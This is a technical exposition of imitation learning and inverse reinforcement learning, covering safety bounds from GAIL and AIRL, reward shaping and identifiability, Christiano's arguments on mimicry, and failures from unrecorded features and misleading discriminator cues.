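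A real robot may well run for longer, so Paternain and colleagues guarantee a level of safety only up to a time chosen in advance. To keep the chance of the act below 1% up to step 1,000 with γ = 0.99, the discounted total must be at most 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0000004. With γ = 0.999, this limit rises to about 0.0037. Without discounting, if the total over a task of fixed length is ε, the chance of the act occurring during the task is at most ε.

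The limit may also be too pessimistic, because the total counts repetitions. A robot that enters the bed 50 times on one trip in 10,000 has an undiscounted total of 0.005, although its chance of entering the bed on a given trip is only 0.0001.

In Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, the policy learned from the driver who avoided other cars closely matched that driver's features, but it occasionally collided or left the road on the left. The driver did neither in 1,200 recorded steps. The policy spent 0.0001 of its time in collision and 0.0004 off the road on the left. At ten steps a second, that is roughly one step in collision every 17 minutes and one off the road on the left every four minutes.

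### When the whole occupancy measure matches

Someone has to think of an act in advance to give it its own feature. The occupancy measure has an entry for every state-action pair, so matching it covers every act that the recorded states and actions can express. If the two measures are equal, the learner's policy equals the expert's in every state the expert visits, because a policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure by division. The expert's entries are 0 for the states it never visits, so the learner's are too, and the learner never visits those states either.

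The limit then extends to whole sequences of actions. The learner and the expert start from the same distribution of states, choose actions with the same probabilities and face the same transitions. If the expert's choices depend only on the recorded state, each sequence of states and actions therefore has the same probability under the learner as under the expert.

To handle a near match, we multiply both occupancy measures by 1 − γ so that each sums to 1. Each measure then gives the probability of finding a given state-action pair at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps more likely to be chosen. Let p be the expert's scaled measure, q the learner's, and m their average. The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of state-action pairs.

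Pinsker's inequality states that KL(p ‖ m) is at least 2 TV(p, m)². Because m is halfway between p and q, its distance from each is half of TV(p, q). Writing J for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the sum of the two terms that Ho and Ermon use:

J = KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)

≥ 2 (TV/2)² + 2 (TV/2)² = TV²

so TV(p, q) ≤ √J

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same bound for GAIL, with the divergence defined as half of this sum.

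A stronger limit holds for acts the expert never performs, and it follows from the discriminator's objective. J equals log 4 plus the highest value that any discriminator D can reach on Σ p log D + Σ q log(1 − D). Take a discriminator that outputs 0 for the forbidden act and 1/2 for everything else, and let u be the share of the learner's steps that contain the act. This discriminator scores −log 2 on the expert's steps and −(1 − u) log 2 on the learner's. The best discriminator does at least as well, so

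J ≥ log 4 − log 2 − (1 − u) log 2 = u log 2

and u is at most J / log 2, or about 1.44 J. For the robot that crosses the flower bed on every fourth trip, with each trip counted as one action, J is 0.19. The square-root bound allows it to cross on up to 44% of trips and the stronger one on up to 28%, while the true figure is 25%.

The difference is larger when J is small. The table's last column converts the share of steps into a chance over time by dividing it by 1 − γ and then by γ¹⁰⁰, with γ = 0.99.

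| J | Largest difference for any event | Largest share for an act the expert never performs | Chance of that act by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.4% | No limit |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.014% | 3.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.00014% | 0.04% |

With the square-root bound, the last figure would be 27% instead of 0.04%. AIRL minimises the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), if its discriminator is optimal in every round. This divergence is stricter still, because any finite value rules out such acts.

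Behavioural cloning gives a much weaker limit. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) bounds the gap in value between expert and learner for both methods. If the reward is −1 for each occurrence of the forbidden act, the gap is the learner's discounted total for that act. If a clone's KL divergence from the expert averages ε over the states the expert visits, its total can be as high as 2√2 · √ε / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.000001, that is 28, out of a possible 100. For a learner with J = 0.000001, the square-root bound gives √J / (1 − γ) = 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two divergences measure different things, but the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the clone's compounding errors.

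### A limit without resets

All of these results concern tasks that the learner can restart and practise. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a related limit for a learner that cannot restart. Their method, which is not adversarial, keeps a set of possible models of the expert, each with a probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the expert act. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the expert to act.

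Suppose one leading model of the gardener gives a probability of 0.8 that the gardener goes left at the fork, and another gives 0.6. The learner goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.2, and asks the gardener the rest of the time. If the true gardener is among the leading models, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the gardener is to take it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks for help less often over time, and that an event that is sufficiently unlikely when the expert acts stays unlikely when the learner acts. They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit.

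The true agent was one of the roughly half a million models the learner started with, but Cohen and colleagues accept that a real expert will rarely match any model exactly. Their limit also weakens as the run gets longer, and as an event becomes less likely under the expert, the limit falls much more slowly than the event's probability. But it covers events made up of many steps, and nobody has to list the dangerous ones.

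### The premises

For the adversarial methods, the argument from matching to safe actions has three main premises:

- **The environment is the same.** Feature expectations depend on the transitions as well as the policy, so a match achieved in one garden says nothing certain about another.
- **Training has converged.** The learner has to match the expert's true behaviour, not only the recorded part of it, or come close enough for ε to be small.
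- **A feature registers the act.** For GAIL and AIRL, this means that the act must show up in the recorded states and actions, and that the discriminator must be able to detect it.

Each premise can fail, but if all three hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. It doesn't depend on whether the learned reward is right or on what the learner would do in states it never reaches.

### The reward as a classifier for "human"

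Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reads Abbeel and Ng's method in much this way. In his Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he points out that each reward in the max-margin algorithm is in effect a classifier that separates the human from every policy found so far. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier labels "human".

The garden example fits this interpretation. The first reward function that the projection algorithm found gave the robot more reward for taking longer. That would be a strange thing for the gardener to want, but it is a sensible way to distinguish the gardener from a robot that cuts through the flower bed.

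Christiano concludes that the learner reproduces every "linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstrations and never outperforms the expert. If the gardener stops at every gate and stopping is a feature, the robot will stop just as often, whether or not stopping serves a purpose. This is compatible with Abbeel and Ng's promise of results "comparable to or better than" the expert's, because Christiano describes an exact match, while a learner that matches the features only approximately may perform slightly better than the expert.

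Problems begin when the learner can't match the human. In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. A learner trained to get stars may then score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

Abbeel and Ng's method can partly avoid this, because it can return the mixture of policies whose features are closest to the human's. If the learner is able to match the human's score, this mixture matches it and falls short only on stars. A learner that follows only the latest classifier is not guaranteed to match the score, even if it is able to.

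Arbital's *Against mimicry* gives a second example, which is harder to avoid. A human stacks blocks successfully in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. The robot therefore imitates the human most closely by failing every time. The same is true under GAIL's own measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If each outcome counts as one action, the divergence from the human is 1.19 for a robot that always fails and 1.32 for one that stacks slowly on 95% of attempts.

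The engineer wants the robot to stack slowly, which the human never does. Christiano says the main advantage of imitation is that the learner "never does anything you wouldn't do", but that this isn't guaranteed when the match is inexact. He is right about acts nobody has thought of. But if an act has its own feature, an engineer can measure how often the learner performs it, and the limit of ε/γᵗ holds however badly the learner matches the human on everything else.

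### Adapting the demonstrations

Christiano's remedy is to change what the human does. In the video game, the human inspects the classifier, sees that it relies on stars, and so stops collecting them. The classifier has to learn a different rule, and the process repeats. If the classifier is linear, the human may be able to read the rule from its weights. In the blocks example, the human could take 10 seconds per attempt, a pace the robot can match.

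Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game. The human always completes the task and, subject to that, tries to look like the machine. The machine tries only to look like the human, and an evaluator guesses which is which. The game ends when the evaluator can't tell them apart or when either the human or the machine can't improve.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect safe behaviour from such a machine. First, only the human chooses actions for their effects on the world, so the machine is unlikely to engineer a catastrophe. Second, a human would also be very unlikely to cause one, so an evaluator that recognises catastrophic consequences will attribute them to the machine, giving it an incentive to avoid them. The second reason is the argument from the 0-or-1 feature, with a trained evaluator in place of the engineer's list. It requires an evaluator that can recognise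 the catastrophe and a human who can understand the evaluator well enough to adapt to it.

### What the limit costs

The game can teach only tasks that both players can complete in ways the evaluator can't distinguish, which Christiano calls the intersection of the two players. This may be much less than either can do alone. If the human can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move.

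Requiring a policy to match the expert's features also rules out improvements on the expert's behaviour. A robot that finds a safe, quicker path through the garden is not allowed to use it if the gardener never did. Syed and Schapire's game produces learners that outperform the expert, but only because they are allowed to act in ways the expert never did.

Demonstrations from several experts allow the learner more freedom. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that the experts want different things but all obey the same constraints, each of which sets a maximum for some weighted sum of the features. The learner may adopt any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts'. If every expert stays within a limit, so does every such average, even if the learner doesn't know the limit. For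 example, if one gardener always takes the direct route and another the long wait, a robot with a new goal may mix the two in any proportion, but its total for entering the flower bed remains 0. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, because any policy outside this set breaks some constraint that the experts might have been following.

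They also show that a recovered reward may not preserve such a constraint. Suppose a gardener in a hurry is allowed to cross the bed on at most one trip in ten, and does so exactly that often. A reward under which this mixture is optimal must score the bed route and the direct route equally, so a robot that maximises it may cross the bed every time. A bonus for randomness could restore the mixture, but a robot that matches the gardener's features keeps to one trip in ten without that bonus.

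Christiano answers the wider worry that imitation can't take machines beyond human ability by suggesting that the experts may themselves use AI. A person could direct one system that handles basic movements, and recordings of this could train a second system to carry out the whole task. The second system could then help with harder demonstrations. He suspects that this approach could make full use of whatever AI is available, but calls this a big open question. He thinks a more serious problem with imitation is that copying how someone reaches a goal is often harder than reaching it some other way.

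Learning from a person working with AI assistants means the learner can perform better, but it also changes what the limit guarantees. The learner will avoid what the person and the assistants together never do. If an assistant sometimes drives through the flower bed and the person doesn't notice, the demonstrations will include those trips, and a learner that matches the demonstrations will drive through the flower bed too.

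## Whether the recovered reward is the expert's own

The limits in the previous section apply whether or not the learned reward is correct, but an engineer who wants to reuse the reward needs it to be correct. A policy can match the gardener perfectly even when the reward it was trained on is wrong. The error shows only when someone moves a hedge and trains a new policy on that reward.

### A reward that works in only one garden

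The commonest way for a reward to be wrong without showing it is reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ when it enters a state and pays Φ when it leaves. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for the one at the start:

Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy starts from the same state, so shaping changes each policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policy and, as Fu and colleagues report, also proved that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve it when the transitions are unknown.

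Suppose a robot stands at a fork. A left turn takes it to the door, where it stays. A hedge blocks the right turn, so turning right leaves it at the fork. The true reward is 1 for every step at the door and 0 at the fork, with γ = 0.9. If we shape this reward with Φ = 10 at the door and Φ = 0 at the fork, a left turn earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each step at the door earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

| Reward | Left turn at the fork | Right turn at the fork | Each step at the door |
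|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In this garden, turning left is worth 9 in total under both rewards, and turning right forever is worth 0. Then someone moves the hedge to the left-hand path, which opens the right-hand one. Under the true reward the robot should now turn right, for a total of 9, but the shaped reward gives it 9 every time it drives into the hedge, for a total of 90, and nothing for reaching the door.

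The shaped reward fails in the new garden because the bonus is attached to the action. The 9 was a bonus for arriving at the door, and a left turn no longer leads there. If the engineer recalculated γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from where the robot ends up, hitting the hedge would earn 0 and the shaped reward would work in the new garden too. A reward learned as a table of states and actions has the old garden's transitions built into it.

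### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

AIRL's basic form has this defect, because its f ends up as the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues therefore gave f a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator's formula stays the same, but training now adjusts two functions, g and h. After training, the engineer keeps g as the reward and discards h, which should have absorbed the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot reward the action of turning left itself.

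When actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so one solution is g = r and h = V.

The fork shows how the numbers work out. Suppose the gardener is slightly random, in the maximum entropy sense, and can take two actions at the door, neither of which has any effect. With the true reward above, the gardener turns left on 78.7% of visits to the fork and picks each action at the door half the time. At equilibrium f is the logarithm of these probabilities: −0.24 for left, −1.55 for right and −0.69 for either action at the door. Left and right start from the same state, so only the next state can explain the difference between them:

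0.9 × ( h(door) − h(fork) ) = −0.24 + 1.55 = 1.31

The gap in h is therefore 1.45. Subtracting the equation for a left turn from the equation for staying at the door gives

g(door) − g(fork) = −0.69 + 0.24 + 1.45 = 1.00

which is the true difference. When the hedge moves, a robot trained on g learns to turn right. A robot trained on the basic f, with the same bonus for randomness, still turns left on 78.7% of its attempts.

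### When the split has only one solution

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition dynamics in a given set. Their theorems on when a learned reward is disentangled assume that the dynamics are decomposable, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some single state, perhaps by different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. The fork meets this condition because a robot there can either reach the door or stay where it is.

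A courtyard paved like a chessboard fails the condition if the robot has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the black squares to the white ones. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 0.9 on white squares raises the discounted total by 0 for every route from a white square and by 1 for every route from a black square. The gardener's behaviour therefore gives no evidence against the change. If the robot later gets a brake, it will park on a black square to collect the extra reward. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay put in each state can satisfy the condition.

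Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward r and the learned reward r′ both depend only on the state, that the transitions are decomposable, and that r′ produces the optimal policy in the training environment. It concludes that r′ is disentangled for all transitions. The proof begins with the fact that two maximum entropy policies are equal only if their action values differ by some function of the state, u(s). Substituting this into the equation for the action values gives

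r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[ u(s′) ] − u(s)

Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected u(s′) can't either. If each action has a certain outcome, every state the agent can reach in one step from s must have the same u. Because the links connect all states, u is constant, so r′ differs from r only by a constant. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy, except in tasks that can end early.

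Theorem C.1 applies the same reasoning to AIRL. If the transitions are deterministic and decomposable, and the true reward r depends only on the state, then the optimal f gives g = r plus a constant and h = V plus a constant.

Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward disentangled for all transitions must depend only on the state. The counterexample in its proof works like the moved hedge. An agent alternates between a central state and one of two others, one good and one bad. The learned reward is higher for the action that originally led to the good state, so when the actions are swapped, the agent keeps going to the bad one.

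A quicker argument uses an environment where all the actions in some state lead to the same next state. These actions are equally good under the true reward, so a learned reward that prefers one of them gives a different policy. This argument is sufficient for rewards that depend on the state and action. The theorem as written also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it is too strong for those, because shaping that uses the actual next state leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any transitions.

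### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on random environments with 16 states and four actions. The agent began in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 whenever it acted from state 0. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the advantage. They then drew new transitions and trained again on each reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the state-action reward gave results only marginally better than random actions.

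Fu and colleagues then ran two larger tests. In the first, a point in a small maze had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. The second used Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. They learned a reward from an ant that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs so that it needed a different gait. In both tests, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so they transferred its policy without retraining. The table gives their average scores over five runs.

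| Method | Reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory version | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory version | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as training on the true reward. AIRL with a reward on states and actions did about as well as GAIL's old policy, as expected of a reward that describes the expert's habits. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, while none of the alternatives got it to move forwards at all. Fu and colleagues call the behaviour in these tests optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze better than the ant, whose score was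 well under half of what the true reward achieved.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could also use actions. On Ant, the scores were 1,089 and 1,239, and the differences on the two simpler tasks were small. A state-only reward can't penalise effort, for instance, unless the state records it. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a reward that transfers and one that explains the demonstrations well.

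The learned reward can also deteriorate during training. Fu and colleagues point out that it tends to explain behaviour only near the current policy, because it can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. This makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

Evidence from other groups is thin. *f-IRL* rebuilt AIRL around a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, with a state-only discriminator. In the original environments, its AIRL policies reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other tasks, even after extensive tuning. A policy trained from scratch on the reward recovered for Half-Cheetah scored slightly below zero. The new implementation may be part of the reason, since the 2017 version did well on two of the same robots, but a method this sensitive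 to implementation is hard to rely on.

*f-IRL* also reports results for the disabled ant, but its scores for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those from 2017, and its GAIL score is identical to the one from the maze. These numbers are almost certainly copies, so the table isn't a second test of AIRL. Its new results are 141 for *f-IRL*'s own method and 146 for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, both with state-only rewards. A reward therefore seems to transfer because it is restricted to states, not because of the adversarial game.

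### When outcomes are uncertain

A step in the proof of Theorem 5.1 fails when actions have random outcomes. The expected value of u(s′) must be the same for every action, but two actions can have the same expectation even if u differs between the states they lead to.

Suppose a robot in a shed can stay put, drive to the gate, or take a muddy slope, where it slides to the pond or the compost heap with equal probability. From the gate, the pond and the heap it always returns to the shed. Every state is linked to every other, because the robot can reach all four from the shed. Suppose we now add 1 to the reward at the pond and subtract 1 at the heap. The slope's expected value doesn't change, so the gardener's behaviour fits the new reward as well as the old one. Both rewards depend only on the state. But if someone lays gravel so that the robot can steer, a robot following the new reward will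 go to the pond, even if the gardener would mildly prefer the heap.

Kang's condition for ruling this out is that every function of the state whose expected next value is the same for all actions must be constant. This depends on the environment, so training cannot ensure it. AIRL has a separate problem when outcomes are random. The expert's advantage doesn't depend on which state the robot lands in, but γh(s′) usually does, so the discriminator may be unable to represent the right answer. Kang describes a 2024 variant that solves this second problem, but not the first, by replacing h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the environment.

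Fu and colleagues' method probably succeeded because their 16-state environments had randomly drawn transitions. Comparing the four actions in each state gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns, and with random transitions only a constant is likely to satisfy them all. Real environments are much more regular, which leaves more room for cases like the muddy slope.

Kang shows that the other conditions of Theorem C.1 are needed too. Without any one of them, g may contain some shaping.

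### How many environments it takes

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much a single policy leaves open. Take an expert who is optimal in the maximum entropy sense and gives every action some probability. Now choose any function v(s) at all. Exactly one reward makes the expert's policy optimal with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

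An environment with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. The expert's policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one free number per state, v. With 16 states and four actions, for example, a perfectly known policy provides 48 independent numbers for 64 unknown rewards. Setting v to zero in every state gives log π_E, the reward from AIRL's basic form. This is equivalent to assuming that the expert considers only the immediate reward of each action.

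More environments can supply the missing numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the same expert acts under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. For two environments with a common reward, the formula gives two expressions that have to agree:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[ v₁(s′) ] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[ v₂(s′) ]

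There is one such equation for each state and action, and two unknowns, v₁ and v₂, for each state. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the equations have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of them are independent.

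The two gardens with the hedge on different sides have two states, so the required rank is 3, and their equations have that rank. Recordings of the gardener in both gardens therefore determine the whole reward, including any part that depends on actions. The shaped reward that assigned 9 to a left turn fits the gardener's behaviour in the first garden but not in the second, where the gardener mostly turns right.

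A related test applies when the reward depends only on the state and the expert acts in one environment. It uses the differences between one action's next-state probabilities and another's in each state. Together, these differences must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states, which is Kang's condition in another form. The fork has two states and rank 1, so it passes. The muddy slope has four states and needs rank 3, but its rank is 2, so it fails.

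Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts, in however many environments, can identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. For example, a gardener who can't influence the rain never reveals through their actions whether they want it, so any function of the weather can be added to the reward without changing the gardener's behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless until someone uses the reward in a robot that can affect the weather or, more realistically, the market prices or customer demand that play the same role in economic models.

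The test also requires accurate transition probabilities, because small errors in them can change the rank. Restricting the reward to a short list of features makes it easier to identify, but the features then have to be chosen. Many users don't need to identify the reward completely. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which a reward that fits two environments produces an optimal policy in a third, even if it isn't the true reward.

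Economists usually add knowledge of the reward instead of adding environments. They assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, which Kang calls the anchor action. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose price was known. If the anchor's reward is 0, then

V(s) = γ E[ V(s′) | anchor ] − log π_E(anchor | s)

This equation has a single solution for V, which determines all the other rewards, even if outcomes are random and rewards depend on actions. An error in the anchor's assumed reward changes V and therefore the rewards of the other actions.

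### Experts who are not optimal

All these results assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal, apart from randomness of a known form. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They ask the engineer to set an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the rewards consistent with all of these bounds.

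In the example of the three garden routes, each hour carries a penalty of 1 and entering the flower bed carries an unknown penalty b. An apprentice always takes the long wait, which has a total penalty of 1. The best route has a total penalty of 0.5 or 0.2 + b, whichever is less. If a supervisor knows that the apprentice does at most 0.5 worse per trip than the best route, then the best route's penalty must be at least 0.5, so b is at least 0.3. The direct route is best exactly when b is in this range, so the supervisor can identify it as the best route although nobody demonstrated it. A maximum entropy method trained on the same trips would recover a reward that favours longer trips.

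Mistakes can even give information about the reward that perfect behaviour does not. The gardener's own trips fit a flower-bed penalty of 0.31 or 31 equally well. If a careless colleague always drives through the bed and loses at most 0.4 per trip by doing so, the penalty is at most 0.7. If the direct path then closes, crossing the bed reduces the reward by at most 0.9 and waiting reduces it by 1, so the robot should cross.

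Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. It always shrinks the set if the new demonstrator's stated loss is small compared with the time they spend on state–action pairs that nobody has visited before. They measure the remaining error as the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. They prove that this error is at most the distance from the optimal occupancy measure to some mixture of the demonstrators' measures, plus the average stated loss for that mixture. A second theorem shows that recovery is possible without a near-optimal demonstrator, as with the apprentice, if for every wrong reward some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it. Maximum entropy methods and methods that rank demonstrators can keep a fixed error even when the first bound is arbitrarily small.

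The weak point is the stated losses, which must come from outside the demonstrations. If the true penalty for the flower bed is 2, the careless colleague loses 1.7 per trip. A supervisor who says this loss is at most 0.4 will exclude the true reward without any warning, and the robot will drive over the flowers. Looser limits avoid this but exclude fewer rewards. Uninformative rewards, such as one that assigns the same value to everything, also pass every test, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to choose a useful reward from the set.

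### A wrong model of the expert

A more basic error is to misjudge how the expert's choices depend on the reward. Even a wrong discount factor changes the recovered reward. In the example of the slightly random gardener, suppose the engineer assumes γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9. The gap in h becomes 1.31/0.5 = 2.62, and the recovered reward for the door is about 2.2 higher than for the fork, when the true difference is 1. The fit to the gardener's behaviour is just as good as before, so the engineer cannot detect the mistake from the demonstrations.

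Human habits such as procrastination cause larger errors. Suppose that pruning the roses takes effort worth 1 and brings a later benefit worth 3, and that the gardener counts anything after today at half its value. Pruning today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while planning to prune tomorrow is worth half of 2, which is 1. The gardener therefore puts it off until the day of the deadline. A model that assumes a consistent planner, with a tiny penalty for delay, predicts that anyone who values the roses at more than 1 will prune on the first day. After a week of observations without pruning, it infers that the gardener values them too little to justify the effort. A robot trained on that reward leaves the roses unpruned, whereas a robot that matches the gardener's behaviour prunes them on the last day.

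A method can also infer the wrong reward when the expert lacks knowledge. If a gardener doesn't know that the direct path has reopened and keeps taking the long way, a method that assumes full knowledge will infer that the gardener dislikes the direct path. Even a reward that predicts behaviour accurately can be wrong. If someone waters a bare bed for 99 days and cuts the flowers on the hundredth, the theory that they just enjoy watering is right on 99% of the days but misses that they wanted the flowers.

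An engineer might try to learn both the reward and how the expert chooses actions. But an expert who always maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who always minimizes its negative. This is true in every environment, so observing the expert in more environments, which identifies the reward when the kind of planner is known, doesn't help here. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much either, because the two differ only in the sign of the reward and in whether the expert maximizes or minimizes it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives the general argument. To choose between such explanations, the engineer has to assume something about how people make decisions that recordings of their behaviour cannot provide.

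## What matching leaves free: unmeasured features and rare events

Matching limits what a policy can do even if the learned reward is wrong. But it covers only the quantities that someone has recorded, and feature matching controls only their averages. So a policy can match the gardener perfectly in the training garden and still do things the gardener never does.

### Leaving the flower bed off the list

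Suppose the engineer records delivery and time but not the flower bed. As shown earlier, a robot that takes the bed route on 62.5% of trips and the long wait on the rest matches the gardener exactly on the recorded features. The bound on value therefore guarantees zero loss under any reward that depends only on delivery and time. If entering the bed carries a penalty of 31, the real loss is 0.625 × 31, or about 19 per trip. More demonstrations and longer training don't reduce this loss, because the recorded features already match.

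A robot that matches the gardener's average time must make three long waits for every five trips through the bed, but the share of its trips that go through the bed can be anything from zero to 62.5%. This is possible because the gardener's half hour lies between the times of the other two routes. Suppose the engineer adds a feature that is 1 whenever a trip takes anything other than half an hour. The gardener's total for this feature is 0, so a robot that matches it has to take the direct route every time. The feature is defined without reference to the flowers, and it protects them only because the bed route happens to take a different amount of time.

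Ho and Ermon explain this kind of failure through the equivalence between matching features and inferring a reward from them. Matching encodes the expert's behaviour as one of the allowed rewards, and if none of them explains the behaviour well, the policy trained on that reward won't reproduce it. In the garden without the flower-bed feature, only a weight on time can distinguish the routes. A penalty for time makes the bed route best, a bonus makes the long wait best, and a weight of zero makes all three routes equal, so no weight singles out the route the gardener takes.

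### Learning the features

GAIL avoids relying on a person's list of features by using a discriminator. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer method that learns the features and then matches their totals without a discriminator. One network turns each state into a list of numbers. In the version that worked best, a second network predicts the next state from those numbers and the action, which trains the first network to keep the information needed for the prediction.

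A third network estimates the successor features ψ(s, a), which are the expected discounted totals of the learned features after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The program subtracts the policy's average totals from the expert's to get weights w, and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher w·ψ(s, a). These are the same weights as in Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, except that μ̄ is the current policy's feature expectations and the program recalculates the weights after each small adjustment to the policy. If the features depend only on states, the method doesn't need the expert's actions, so it could learn from video or motion capture.

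Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, so an always-positive reward could not help a policy just by encouraging it to prolong the run. The method's average return, scaled between that of a random policy and that of the expert, was 16% higher than that of competing methods. These included behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, which both had access to the expert's actions. Using a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm hardly affected the method but hurt the adversarial ones considerably.

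Features from a random, untrained network worked well for a four-legged robot and poorly for the simulated walker and cheetah. Features trained to separate the expert from the learner did well, but needed the usual tricks for stabilising adversarial training.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, without privileged information, nobody can generally ensure that the features are rich enough to contain the expert's reward. They expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough, and the high returns support this for their tasks. The returns are weaker evidence about side effects, because the true rewards in these simulations measure how well the robot performs the task. Whether the ground is planted may barely affect where a robot will be a moment later, so features that predict motion well could easily leave it out.

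### Discriminators that rely on irrelevant cues

Giving the discriminator more information also gives it more ways to separate the expert from the learner that have nothing to do with the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the learner either by its clumsiness or by some irrelevant difference in the images. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes less informative, so the discriminator has to rely more on the irrelevant difference. The reward then stops depending on what the learner does, and the learner's performance gets worse. The problem is most serious when the learner can't change the irrelevant difference, as with the brightness of the room or the initial position of an object.

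Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block, and in a harder version two other blocks lay nearby. The extra blocks were irrelevant to the task, but GAIL's discriminator learned to recognise the 100 initial arrangements of blocks in the demonstrations. On 25 held-out demonstrations, it classified the human as the robot. GAIL did much better when the robot's training attempts started from the arrangements in the demonstrations, so that the blocks no longer distinguished the robot from the human.

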